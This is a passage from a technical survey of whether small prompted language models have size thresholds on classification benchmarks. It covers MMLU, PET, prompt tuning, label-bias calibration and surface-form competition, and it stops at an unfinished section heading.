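The fine-tuned models' results make it unlikely that Curie scored 26% only because it was too small. The 3B UnifiedQA model beat it by almost 18 points, probably with half as many parameters. Fine-tuned GPT-2 scored 32.4% and prompted Babbage 24.9%, although both are causal models and probably close in size. About 1,800 practice questions cannot teach much of the content of 57 subjects, and UnifiedQA was not trained on them, so most of what these models knew about law or medicine must have come from pretraining or, for UnifiedQA, from other question-answering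 data. The comparison is imperfect because the model families differ in pretraining text and architecture, and UnifiedQA did not have to answer with a letter.

Lack of knowledge did hold back the smallest models. RoBERTa-base scored barely above chance even after fine-tuning. Hendrycks and colleagues added some 2,000 law questions to its training, which brought its accuracy on professional law to 32.8%. Further pretraining on 1.6 million summaries of legal cases raised this to 36.1%. A small model can therefore do poorly on MMLU because it lacks the knowledge or because it cannot give the answer in the required form, and the average score does not separate the two causes.

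UnifiedQA improved steadily, gaining 2.6 points per doubling in size from 60M to 3B parameters and 2.8 from 3B to 11B. GPT-3's rise is also less abrupt than it looks. If Curie has 6.7B parameters, the 17.9-point gain from Curie to Davinci is spread over 4.7 doublings, an average of 3.8 points per doubling. Fine-tuned models sometimes improved faster than that. Qwen3, for example, gained 6.6 points per doubling on HellaSwag between 0.6B and 1.7B. The prompted curve differs in its long flat stretch before the rise. The experiment had no model between 6.7B and 175B, so it cannot show whether accuracy climbed steadily over that range or shot up just before 175B.

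The improvement at 175B was uneven across subjects. Davinci, the largest model, scored 69% on US foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry, and was still at chance on some subjects. Its overall accuracy was 43.9%, compared with 34.5% for crowd workers without special training and the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for experts. Without solved examples, it scored 37.7%, while the smaller models stayed around 25%.

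HellaSwag, which also has four options per question, shows that prompting alone does not produce a flat stretch in accuracy. In the GPT-3 paper's results without examples, accuracy was already 33.7% for the smallest model and rose with each increase in size, reaching 78.9% at 175B. The models had to rate whole sentence endings, which is close to what they did in pretraining, and the task requires less specialist knowledge.

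### Masked models with prompts

GPT-3 is a causal model, so its thresholds could result from causal pretraining. Samuel tested this by running the GPT-3 evaluation on DeBERTa, a masked model from the same year, in four sizes from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

Prompting a masked model takes some adaptation. A causal model rates an answer option by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The nearest equivalent for a masked model is to hide one token at a time and predict it from everything else, but this makes long words look far too likely, since most of the word stays visible. By this method, DeBERTa rated "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious" about ten million times as likely as "super". Samuel reduced the problem by hiding the next two tokens as well. The score of an option w₁, …, w_k after the prompt c is then

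score = Σ log p(wᵢ | c, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁, wᵢ₊₃, …, w_k), summed over every position i.

With one solved example, DeBERTa's average score rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of its size. Brown and colleagues' results for more GPT-3 sizes put the largest model's score in context:

| One example in the prompt | BoolQ | COPA | RTE | SuperGLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa 1.5B | 82.1 | 84.2 | 64.1 | 68.4 |
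| GPT-3 1.3B | 63.7 | 74.0 | 49.5 | 57.8 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 68.7 | 82.0 | 54.9 | 59.7 |
| GPT-3 175B | 76.7 | 87.0 | 70.4 | 68.9 |

On RTE, DeBERTa scored clearly above chance at a size where GPT-3 scored at about chance. DeBERTa's longer training does not seem to explain the difference. It used 8.0 × 10²¹ operations, against 2.4 × 10²¹ for GPT-3 1.3B. At GPT-3's ratio of operations to parameters, that would be enough to train a model with about 4.3 billion parameters. The GPT-3 models on either side of that size, 2.7B and 6.7B, both scored 54.9% on RTE and averaged 61.2 and 59.7 on SuperGLUE. DeBERTa was also tested with prompts that Brown and colleagues had written for GPT-3.

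The tie with GPT-3 175B holds only for one example. With more examples DeBERTa improved to 69.6, while GPT-3 175B reached 73.2.

The RTE threshold at 13B parameters or above applies to GPT-3, not to prompted models in general. Causal pretraining may partly explain why GPT-3 differs from DeBERTa, but the experiment cannot isolate its effect. DeBERTa was also trained on a smaller, cleaner collection of text, with dozens of passes over it, and Samuel scored its answer options differently.

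The WiC results are evidence that causal pretraining is not the only cause of poor performance. Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 failed this task because it reads only from left to right, and proposed a large bidirectional model as a remedy. DeBERTa, a bidirectional model with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 50.3% with one example and 50.8% with more, no better than GPT-3. A bidirectional model of GPT-3's full size might have done better, but these studies did not include one. Wei and colleagues report that PaLM, a causal model from Google, beat chance on WiC when it grew from 62 to 540 billion parameters, so bidirectional reading is not necessary at that size.

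### One task, many prompts

All the curves so far use one prompt per task. EleutherAI tried many prompts on SST, the film-review data behind SST-2, to test whether larger models handle a wider variety of wordings. The table gives the mean accuracy across prompts and the standard deviation between them. GPT-Neo is EleutherAI's family of causal models, and EleutherAI estimated the sizes of the GPT-3 models.

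| Model | Parameters | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | about 350M | 51.9 | 3.7 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | about 1.3B | 69.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-3 Curie | about 6.7B | 67.4 | 8.1 |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3B | 63.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7B | 56.5 | 6.8 |

In both families, a smaller model beat a larger one. The spread between prompts tended to grow with accuracy, so larger models did not depend less on the wording. Ada's small spread does not show robustness, because a model that guesses will get about 50% with any prompt.

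Prompts that worked well for one model were no more likely than others to work well for another, which EleutherAI did not expect. No single prompt therefore gives every model a fair test. If scores are roughly normally distributed and unrelated between models, a researcher who picked one prompt at random would find Curie ahead of Babbage about 43% of the time, and would report that accuracy rises with size in those cases and falls in the rest. But Babbage would beat Ada with about 97% of prompts, so GPT-3 does seem to have a threshold on this task somewhere around a billion parameters.

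That threshold does not apply to other kinds of model. RoBERTa-large, a masked model about the size of Ada, scored 83.6% on SST-2 when Gao and colleagues prompted it without fine-tuning.

### The 2022 catalogue

Wei and colleagues gathered such cases from the literature when they defined emergent abilities. Several of them are classification or multiple-choice tasks:

- In toxicity classification, where the model judges whether an online comment is toxic, Gopher (a causal model from DeepMind) first beat chance at 7.1 billion parameters.
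- On TruthfulQA, which consists of questions that invite popular misconceptions, small Gopher models did no better than chance, and the one with 280 billion parameters beat it by more than 20 points.
- On MMLU, models of roughly 10 billion parameters or fewer were at chance in three families, and the larger ones, with 70 to 280 billion, were well above it.
- On WiC, GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla stayed at chance at every size, and only PaLM 540B got above it.

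Each size given is that of the smallest tested model that beat chance, so it is an upper limit on the threshold. The true threshold could be anywhere between that size and the next smaller model tested, and these gaps are wide. PaLM's two sizes on WiC differ by more than a factor of eight.

GPT-3 did not beat chance on TruthfulQA at any size, but this result understates its general ability because the benchmark's developers chose questions that GPT-3 models tended to get wrong.

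The catalogue also contains evidence that parameter count alone does not set the threshold. Chinchilla, trained with about as much computation as Gopher, beat chance on MMLU with 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion scored close to chance.

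## Small models that are trained on prompts

Small prompted models may score at chance because of the prompt or because their weights were not trained on the task. Researchers can find out which matters by keeping the prompt and training the weights.

Schick and Schütze used prompts to train ALBERT-xxlarge, a masked language model with 223 million parameters, on 32 labelled examples per task. They also tested each half of the method alone.

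| ALBERT, 223M | CB | RTE | Average of three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, no training | 33.5 | 55.0 | 38.5 |
| Training with a new head, no prompts | 60.7 | 50.2 | 43.0 |
| Training on prompts | 85.1 | 69.8 | 66.6 |

CB is like RTE but has three labels. The average also includes a second score for CB and a score for MultiRC, where the model judges whether an answer to a question about a passage is correct. On RTE, prompts alone and training alone both give scores that guessing could produce, while the combination reaches 69.8%. A model of this size can therefore do the task in the prompt format. Thirty-two examples are too few to teach the task through a new head, so much of what the trained model uses must come from pretraining.

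Gao and colleagues found the same pattern on RTE with RoBERTa-large. The model scored 51.3% with a prompt alone, 54.4% with a new head and 69.1% after training on the prompt. With 32 labelled examples in the prompt and no training, it scored 60.4%. The main exception was CoLA, the grammar task, where the model scored 33.9 with a new head and 9.3 after training on the prompt. Gao and colleagues suggest that this is because ungrammatical sentences are unlike anything the model saw in pretraining.

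### Pattern-exploiting training

The last row of the table shows pattern-exploiting training (PET), from Schick and Schütze's earlier paper. To predict the star rating of a restaurant review, PET works as follows.

1. Write several patterns, each with one gap. One of the four for this task puts "It was ___." before the review, and another puts "In summary, the restaurant is ___." after it.
2. Choose a label word for each class. One to five stars become "terrible", "bad", "okay", "good" and "great".
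3. For each pattern, train three copies of the model on the labelled reviews, with different seeds. The loss is (1 − α) · L(label words) + α · L(masked), with α = 0.0001. The second term is the pretraining loss, which keeps the model from forgetting how to predict text.
4. Use all the copies to score a large set of unlabelled reviews. The score of each label is a weighted average over the copies, in which a pattern counts for more if it was accurate before training. Halve these scores and apply softmax to get "soft labels", which are probabilities and not a single answer. Halving makes them less extreme, so scores of 3 and 1 become 73% and 27% instead of 88% and 12%.
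5. Train one ordinary classifier with a new head on the soft labels.

The last step replaces twelve models with one and trains the new head on thousands of examples. The table shows accuracies for RoBERTa-large.

| Labelled examples | Method | Yelp (5 classes) | AG News (4) | Yahoo (10) | MNLI (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Average untrained prompt | 33.8 | 69.5 | 44.0 | 39.1 |
| 10 | New head | 21.1 | 25.0 | 10.1 | 34.2 |
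| 10 | PET | 52.9 | 87.5 | 63.8 | 41.8 |
| 100 | New head | 53.0 | 86.0 | 62.9 | 47.9 |
| 100 | PET | 61.9 | 88.3 | 69.2 | 74.7 |
| 1,000 | New head | 63.0 | 86.9 | 70.5 | 73.1 |
| 1,000 | PET | 64.8 | 86.9 | 72.7 | 85.3 |

With 10 examples, the new head is at chance on all four tasks for lack of labels.

Schick and Schütze also tried an iterative version with no labelled examples. They used untrained prompts to label the texts with the most confident predictions, trained new copies of the model on those labels, and enlarged the training set fivefold with each round. On Yahoo questions, which are sorted by topic, accuracy reached 70.7%, about the same as a new head trained on 1,000 human labels. The best single untrained prompt had scored 56.4%. The model was given no correct answers, so on this task it must already have been able to tell the topics apart, and the untrained prompts brought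 out only part of that ability. However, people supplied the patterns and label words, and some of the gain comes from averaging many models. On MNLI, the iterative version reached only 53.6%, far below the 73.1% of a new head trained on 1,000 labels.

### ALBERT against GPT-3

With PET and 32 labelled examples, ALBERT averaged 74.1 across the eight SuperGLUE tasks. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, a model 785 times as large, averaged 73.2. ALBERT beat the GPT-3 model nearest to it in size by 18 points, but its 0.9-point lead over the largest one is too small to count, because the choice of training examples can change the score by more than that. When Schick and Schütze drew different sets of 32 examples, ALBERT's average over CB, RTE and MultiRC ranged from 63.2 to 68.0, compared with 65.4 for GPT-3. Both models performed at chance on WiC, a word-sense task, where ALBERT scored 52.4%.

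One objection to the comparison is that PET had up to 20,000 unlabelled texts per task, while GPT-3 had none. But PET did not need them for accuracy. When the trained copies vote, without the last two steps, they average 68.0 on the three tasks, compared with 66.6 for the final classifier. Gao and colleagues also used no unlabelled text.

Hand-written patterns are a weaker objection, since people wrote GPT-3's prompts too. With GPT-3's wording, PET scored 63.1 on the three tasks, 2.3 points below GPT-3. That wording helped on RTE but hurt badly on MultiRC, and combining it with PET's original patterns gave 68.3. Gao and colleagues used T5 to generate patterns, which did about as well as hand-written ones on film reviews and better on RTE (73.9% against 69.1%).

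The kind of model matters much more. Schick and Schütze repeated the experiment, without the last two steps, on three models:

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining | RTE | Average of three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 223M | masked | 74.7 | 71.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355M | masked | 62.8 | 63.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345M | causal | 47.7 | 52.0 |

By the same average, the prompted GPT-3 of 350 million parameters scores 44.0. GPT-2, a causal model of the same size, scores about 8 points higher when trained on prompts, and ALBERT scores another 20 points above that. Most of ALBERT's lead over small GPT-3 models on these tasks therefore comes from the model rather than from training on prompts. GPT-2 also stayed at chance on RTE, so training with 32 examples and a prompt does not raise every small model above chance. GPT-2 also differs from the other two models in its pretraining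 text, so causal pretraining may not be why it scores lower.

### The value of a prompt in labelled examples

Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, put a number on the benefit. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large 1,892 times, with a new head or with a prompt, on anything from 10 examples to the full training set. Let n(head, a) and n(prompt, a) be the numbers of examples that each method needs to reach accuracy a. The value of the prompt is the average difference over the range of accuracies, from a₁ to a₂, that both methods reach:

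value = ∫ [n(head, a) − n(prompt, a)] da / (a₂ − a₁).

They also replaced the label words with random first names, which say nothing about the task until training gives them a meaning.

| Task | Value of the normal prompt | Value with first names as label words |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 3,506 ± 536 | 3,355 ± 612 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 752 ± 46 | 453 ± 90 |
| RTE | 282 ± 34 | −122 ± 62 |
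| CB | 90 ± 2 | 12 ± 1 |
| WiC | −424 ± 74 | −70 ± 160 |

On the two smallest tasks listed, RTE and CB, nearly all the prompt's benefit comes from the meaning of the label words. On MNLI, the model has enough examples to learn what the names used in place of those words stand for, and the prompt still reduces the number of examples needed by thousands. Le Scao and Rush think that the pattern steers the model towards the task. Those thousands of examples add little accuracy, though, because both curves are nearly flat on large datasets. On WiC, the prompt lowers performance.

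Le Scao and Rush used the best of several patterns for each task, which favours prompting because a classifier head has no patterns to choose from. The advantage is probably small, since in nearly every experiment changing the pattern affected results less than changing the random seed.

Gao and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-large with the wrong label words, using 32 film reviews. Accuracy was 91.5% with "cat" and "dog", close to the 92.7% with "great" and "terrible". Swapping "great" and "terrible" reduced it to 83.2%, still slightly better than training with a new classification head. Poor label words that would ruin an untrained prompt do much less harm when the model is trained on the prompt.

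### Five BERT models and eleven training-set sizes

Those experiments used one or two model sizes. In *Performance-Efficiency Trade-Offs in Adapting Language Models to Text Classification Tasks* (2022), Aina, Voskarides and Blanco trained five BERT models with 11 to 336 million parameters on 20 to 20,480 examples. The table gives mean accuracy over four runs on the Yahoo questions, where random guessing would be 10% accurate.

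| Examples | New head, 11M | 42M | 336M | Prompt, 11M | 42M | 336M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 17 | 10 | 38 | 46 | 52 |
| 80 | 13 | 36 | 31 | 47 | 50 | 53 |
| 160 | 18 | 43 | 43 | 51 | 52 | 57 |
| 320 | 53 | 59 | 64 | 53 | 61 | 60 |
| 2,560 | 64 | 68 | 71 | 64 | 67 | 70 |
| 20,480 | 68 | 70 | 73 | 69 | 70 | 72 |

After training on 20 prompted examples, a model with 11 million parameters gets 38% of the questions right, while a model 30 times as large, trained with a new head instead of prompts, scores at about chance. The two methods perform about equally well from 320 examples on. With a new head and few examples, the largest model is often not the best. At 160 examples, the 110M model averaged 54% and the 336M model 43%, with a standard deviation of 22 points between the larger model's runs. Aina and colleagues suggest that models with fewer parameters to update may depend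 less on their starting weights.

The 11M model with a new head jumps from 18% to 53% when the training set doubles from 160 to 320 examples, which on a graph would look like an emergent ability that depends on data instead of size. Aina and colleagues also raised the small models' learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 at that point, so the crossover at 320 examples may partly reflect the new settings. The extra data clearly helps, because the largest model rose from 43% to 64% with its settings unchanged.

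They also had the prompt-trained 336M model label 10,000 texts and trained the small models on those labels. The whole process used only 20 human labels, yet the 11M model reached 59%, compared with 38% when it was trained directly on the 20 examples. The 11M model is therefore large enough to classify much better than it does after training on 20 examples alone.

### The same OPT models, prompted and fine-tuned

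Claims that prompting generalizes better than fine-tuning often rest on comparisons between a very large prompted model, such as the largest GPT-3, and a small fine-tuned one, such as RoBERTa-large. In some of these comparisons, the small model also got the full training set, while the large one got only a handful of examples. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) removed these differences in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*. They gave seven causal OPT models, all pretrained on the same text, the same number of labelled examples, either in the prompt or as training data for prompt-based fine-tuning.

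The next table shows how many points higher the fine-tuned model scored than the prompted one with 16 examples, averaged over ten draws. The MNLI questions here have two possible answers because Mosbach and colleagues left out the neutral pairs. HANS tests models outside the training domain, using sentence pairs that share many words whether or not one sentence follows from the other. A model that only checks for shared words gets 50%.

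| OPT size | RTE | MNLI | HANS, after RTE examples | HANS, after MNLI examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 350M | 5 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.3B | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2.7B | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 6.7B | 1 | −1 | 12 | 9 |
| 13B | 0 | −3 | 11 | 8 |
| 30B | 1 | −6 | −2 | 0 |

On RTE and MNLI, fine-tuned models outperform prompted ones up to 2.7 billion parameters, but from 6.7 billion the lead disappears or reverses. The prompted 30B model scored 61.7% on RTE. Calculated from the published differences, prompted accuracy was about 53% for models up to 1.3B, the same as always giving the more common answer, and about 62% for those from 6.7B up. Fine-tuned accuracy rose from about 56% at 125M to 64% at 2.7B and then levelled off. When fine-tuned on sixteen examples, the same models thus improve gradually with size rather than in a single step.

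On HANS, the small models score near chance whether prompted or fine-tuned, and fine-tuning does better than prompting only at 6.7B and 13B parameters. Small models that learned RTE from 16 examples probably relied on words shared by the premise and hypothesis.

The table also shows how comparing models of different sizes can mislead. Given RTE examples, the prompted 30B model beats the fine-tuned 125M model by 11 points on HANS. It beats the fine-tuned 30B model by only 2 points, and it loses to the fine-tuned 6.7B model by 2 points.

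Mosbach and colleagues chose the best checkpoint of each fine-tuning run by its score on the evaluation questions themselves, which inflates fine-tuning's scores. They conclude that fine-tuning beats prompting at 30B both in and out of domain, but on MNLI their averages show prompting ahead by 6 points. On HANS, fine-tuning leads at 30B only if one picks the checkpoint by its HANS score. The results for smaller models are more robust, and a second model family, Pythia, gave similar results on RTE and HANS.

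Neither method worked on QQP, the task of recognizing duplicate questions. Always giving the more common answer would score 63%. Only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models beat that, and most prompted models also fell short.

### Training the prompt instead of the model

The opposite experiment is to freeze the weights and train the prompt. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced prompt tuning, in which the prompt consists of vectors instead of words. The model turns an input of n tokens into n vectors, X. Prompt tuning puts p extra vectors, P, in front of them, so the model receives [P; X], and training changes only P. For the largest T5 model, which has 11 billion parameters, five such vectors contain 20,480 trainable numbers.

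Lester and colleagues trained these prompts on the SuperGLUE training sets, using five sizes of T5. Prompt tuning performed worse than full fine-tuning in the smaller models and matched it at 11 billion parameters. The largest model also did well with even a single trained vector, whereas most of the others needed about 20.

With a trained prompt, T5-Large, which has less than a billion parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a written prompt on SuperGLUE. When Lester and colleagues gave the same T5 models GPT-3's written prompts, they scored far below GPT-3 models of comparable size. A frozen small model can therefore do these tasks well if its prompt is trained, although the trained vectors also contain information from the full labelled datasets that no written prompt contains.

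T5's original pretraining used special marker tokens that ordinary text lacks, and the results above depend on 100,000 further training steps on plain text. Without those steps, the smallest model beat the next three sizes. On many tasks the mid-sized models scored 0% because they copied part of the input or returned nothing instead of producing a valid label. Scores hardly varied over three runs, so the drop at these sizes was not due to chance.

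The threshold of about 10 billion parameters for matching fine-tuning did not last long. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *P-Tuning v2*, added trained vectors to every layer of the network, not just to the input. On BoolQ, the three methods compare as follows:

| Model | Parameters | Full fine-tuning | Vectors at the input | Vectors in every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 335M | 77.7 | 67.2 | 75.8 |
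| RoBERTa-large | 355M | 86.9 | 62.3 | 84.8 |
| GLM-xlarge | 2B | 88.3 | 79.7 | 87.0 |
| GLM-xxlarge | 10B | 88.7 | 88.8 | 88.8 |

RoBERTa-large scores about the same as always answering "yes" when vectors are added only at the input, but comes within about 2 points of full fine-tuning when they are added in every layer. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to input vectors being few and influencing the output only indirectly. Their method trains a new classification head and up to 3% as many parameters as the model has, so it is closer to fine-tuning than to prompting.

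*Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to such methods, still gives 10 billion parameters as the size at which plain prompt tuning matches full fine-tuning. A later variant, described in *Efficient Prompt Tuning by Multi-Space Projection and Prompt Fusion* (2024), beat full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE tasks with T5-Large, a much smaller model. The threshold of 10 billion therefore applies only to plain prompt tuning, and it marks the size at which the method matches fine-tuning, which is a stricter standard than beating chance.

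### How many labels a small model needs

ALBERT matched GPT-3 with 32 labelled examples. More recent prompted models are harder to beat. In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base with new heads on growing numbers of examples, and compared them with six prompted models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The table gives the number of labelled examples at which the best fine-tuned model overtook the best prompted one. The number in brackets is how many it needed to stay ahead even when its score is one standard deviation below its average and the prompted model's is one above.

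| Dataset | Classes | To beat a prompt without examples | To beat a prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 350 (900) | 9,000 (20,000) |
| MRPC | 2 | 350 (500) | 375 (700) |
| CoLA | 2 | 350 (700) | 500 (never) |
| BoolQ | 2 | 4,250 (6,000) | 5,000 (never) |
| AG News | 4 | 40 (60) | 300 (800) |
| TREC (types of question) | 6 | 30 (50) | 250 (600) |
| SNIPS (requests to a voice assistant) | 7 | 30 (40) | 50 (never) |
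| DBPedia (topics) | 14 | 40 (40) | 50 (100) |

Pecher and colleagues sum this up as an average of 100 labels across all the models they tested, or two to three times as many once they allow for variation between runs. The median against the best prompted model on each dataset is about 200 labels when the prompt contains no examples and about 340 when it does. The range is more useful than either number, because sorting texts by topic takes a few dozen to a few hundred labels, while yes/no questions about a passage take thousands.

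Pecher and colleagues gave every prompted model a prompt they had optimized for Mistral-7B, which probably lowered the other models' scores. Some prompted models may also have been pretrained on the test datasets, which would have raised their scores. The small models had new classification heads, so with few labels they lacked the advantage that a prompt gives during training. When Pecher and colleagues trained models on prompts instead, including the fairly small Flan-T5-base, 10 labelled examples brought them close to their accuracy with the full dataset.

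The prompted models date from 2024 or earlier. On tasks where stronger models make fewer mistakes, a small model should need more labels to match them. On film reviews, a small model with a new head already needed 9,000 labels to overtake the best prompted model of that time.

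## Getting a label out of a small model

A prompted model can have the information a task requires and still score at chance, because the classifier uses a poor method to turn the model's probabilities into a label. Training on a few dozen examples often raises such a score, but it also changes the weights, so the gain may come from new learning. A cleaner test keeps the weights fixed and changes only the method for choosing the label.

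### A constant preference for one label

A model may score "great" higher than "terrible" whether a film review is positive or negative, for example because "great" is more common in its pretraining text. The difference between the two scores then combines the evidence from the review with a constant bias.

Suppose the two classes are equally common, and the evidence for the right class follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation 1. Without bias, the classifier is right with probability Φ(m), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A bias b helps one class and hurts the other, so

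accuracy = ½ Φ(m + b) + ½ Φ(m − b).

| Mean evidence m | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a bias of 3 | 50% | 51% | 58% | 75% | 92% |
| Accuracy without bias | 69% | 84% | 98% | 99.9% | 100% |

At m = 1, the biased classifier correctly labels nearly all examples of the favoured class but only 2% of the other. Its accuracy hardly changes until the evidence is about as strong as the bias. If m grows steadily with model size, accuracy will stay nearly flat and then rise steeply, even though nothing inside the model has changed suddenly.

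*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found biases of this kind in GPT-3. With one prompt for SST-2, the model gave "Positive" a high probability for most reviews, good or bad, so the usual cut-off of 50% produced many false positives. With a cut-off of 68%, the same probabilities classified 94% of the reviews correctly.

They trace the bias to GPT-3's tendency to predict words that are common in ordinary text, labels that are common among the solved examples in the prompt, and labels that come near the end of the prompt. On DBPedia, which has 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". When the smallest GPT-3 model they tested saw three positive reviews followed by a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. Reversing the order of the examples in a two-example prompt reduced the same model's accuracy from 88.5%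 to 51.3%. A researcher who had tried only the second order might have concluded that the model was too small for the task.

### Calibration

Zhao and colleagues correct the bias without any additional labelled data:

1. Replace the review with a text that has no content, such as "N/A", and keep the rest of the prompt.
2. Record the probabilities of the label words, rescaled to add up to one. One prompt with two examples gave 61.8% for "Positive" and 38.2% for "Negative".
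3. For each real review, divide each label's probability by the one recorded for "N/A", and choose the label with the larger result.

With that prompt, a review at 60% positive now counts as negative, because 0.60 / 0.618 is less than 0.40 / 0.382. In the earlier formula, calibration subtracts an estimate of b from the score difference. It subtracts the same amount for every review, so it cannot add information about any of them. If calibration raises accuracy well above chance, the information was already in the model's probabilities.

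The next table shows accuracy with eight solved examples, averaged over five random sets of examples. The paper gives the smaller model's size as 2.7 billion parameters, but the model is probably Ada, which has about 350 million.

| Task | Smaller GPT-3 | Calibrated | GPT-3 175B | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 54.0 | 82.0 | 95.6 | 95.3 |
| AG News | 50.8 | 72.7 | 79.1 | 84.3 |
| TREC | 29.3 | 44.3 | 45.6 | 66.9 |
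| CB | 43.9 | 53.0 | 59.6 | 65.0 |
| RTE | 49.2 | 54.8 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| DBPedia | 72.6 | 74.8 | 82.3 | 86.9 |

On film reviews, calibration shrinks the gap between the two models from 42 points to 13, so about two thirds of the apparent effect of size came from label bias. The scores roughly fit the illustration. An unbiased accuracy of 82% corresponds to m = 0.9, and a bias of 2.3 would lower that to 54%. The fit is not exact because the scores are averages over prompts whose biases differ.

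On RTE, by contrast, calibration left the smaller model at 54.8%, close to the 53% it would score by always giving the more common answer. Label bias therefore does not explain why small GPT-3 models fail on this task. On TREC, where the task is to classify questions by type, calibration helped the larger model more and widened the gap between the two models.

Large models are biased too. Without solved examples, calibration raised accuracy over the six tasks by an average of 16.6 points for the 175B model and 8.9 for the smaller one. With eight examples, the gains were 5.9 points for the 175B model and 13.6 for the smaller one. The examples apparently reduce the larger model's bias more, which would widen its apparent lead over an uncalibrated small model.

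Calibration can also lower accuracy. When the prompt had no examples, it reduced GPT-2's accuracy on CB from 44.6% to 17.9%, probably because "N/A" is a poor stand-in for a passage followed by a question. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes later methods that estimate the bias from random words in the task's texts or from a batch of real inputs.

### Competition among wordings

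Another problem arises when the answer options are phrases instead of fixed labels. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A language model spreads its probability over every possible answer, including "Bathtub" and "A bathtub", which are not among the options. These take probability away from "Whirlpool bath", so a wrong but common word such as "Puddle" can score higher than it, even if the model gives most of its probability to baths of some kind.

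Their correction divides an option's probability by the probability it would have without the question:

score(y) = log P(y | question) − log P(y | a short neutral phrase),

where the neutral phrase might be just "the answer is:". An option now wins if the question makes it much more likely than usual. For fixed labels, this is almost the same operation as calibration, but it also works when every question has its own options.

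The size threshold on OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions, depends on the choice of score. The table gives EleutherAI's size estimates for the GPT-3 models instead of the paper's, which are doubtful.

| Score used | Ada, about 350M | Babbage, about 1.3B | Curie, about 6.7B | Davinci, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the option | 17.2 | 22.4 | 28.2 | 33.2 |
| Average log-probability per token | 27.2 | 35.4 | 41.2 | 43.8 |
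| Corrected for wording | 42.8 | 48.0 | 50.4 | 58.0 |

On 500 questions, 95% of models that guess at random would score between 21.2% and 28.8%. Only the largest model beats guessing when options are scored by plain probability. The threshold lies between Ada and Babbage with the per-token average, and even Ada is far above chance with the correction. Plain probability does badly because the right answers in this test tend to be unusual phrases. The option that is most probable without the question is right only about 10% of the time.

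The effect on a whole curve is clearest for SST-2. Holtzman and colleagues averaged accuracy over 15 prompts without solved examples:

| Model | Plain probability | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 125M | 56.8 | 58.8 |
| GPT-2, 350M | 58.0 | 60.3 |
| GPT-2, 760M | 57.0 | 67.7 |
| GPT-2, 1.6B | 57.3 | 69.8 |
| GPT-3 Ada | 56.1 | 66.2 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 59.5 | 67.9 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 63.0 | 71.7 |
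| GPT-3 Davinci | 72.5 | 74.8 |

The uncorrected scores stay between 56% and 60% for six models and then climb to 72.5%, which looks like a threshold at several billion parameters. After correction, most of the improvement occurs among the GPT-2 models, where the uncorrected curve is flat. The standard deviation of accuracy across prompts is as high as 16 points, so small differences between neighbouring models mean little, but the change in the curve's shape is large.

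Holtzman and colleagues conclude that plain probability gives poor results mainly because different wordings compete. They tested this on COPA, where the model picks the likelier cause or effect. The original questions compare two endings for an opening such as "The bar closed because". The reversed questions compare how well two openings, "It was crowded so" and "It was 3 AM so", predict the same ending, "the bar closed". Because the scored words are identical for both options, they cannot compete. If competition were the main problem, reversing the questions should raise the accuracy of plain probability to the level the correction reaches on the original questions, which is 74.8% averaged over their eight models. It rises only from 71.9% to 72.7%. They attribute this to the less natural phrasing of the reversed questions, which is possible, but the evidence for competition on COPA is weaker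 than their conclusion suggests. The correction works, but part of its benefit may come from cancelling the model's general preference for common phrases.

It also doesn't always work. On HellaSwag, it lowers Davinci's accuracy from 77.2% (per-token average) to 53.5%, because the wrong endings are often strange in themselves and it discards information about how plausible each ending is on its own. On ARC-Easy, the easier of two sets of school science questions, plain probability works best.

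A later, broader comparison found no average benefit from this correction. In *Small Language Models are Good Too*, Lepagnol, Gerald and colleagues (2024) prompted 72 models of 77 million to 40 billion parameters on 15 classification datasets, using several scores, including this correction. The choice of score made no significant difference (p = 0.51 for causal models and 0.61 for models built like T5). They tested its effect for each architecture as a whole, so gains on some datasets could have cancelled losses on others. They also found no significant link between model size and performance on 10 of the 15 datasets. A model with 783 million parameters did best on IMDB film reviews, with 93.3%. Many of the small models, including that one, had already been trained on written instructions, so the results are limited evidence about models with only ordinary pretraining. They do show that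 prompted classification with small models doesn't always involve a size threshold.

### Letters or option text

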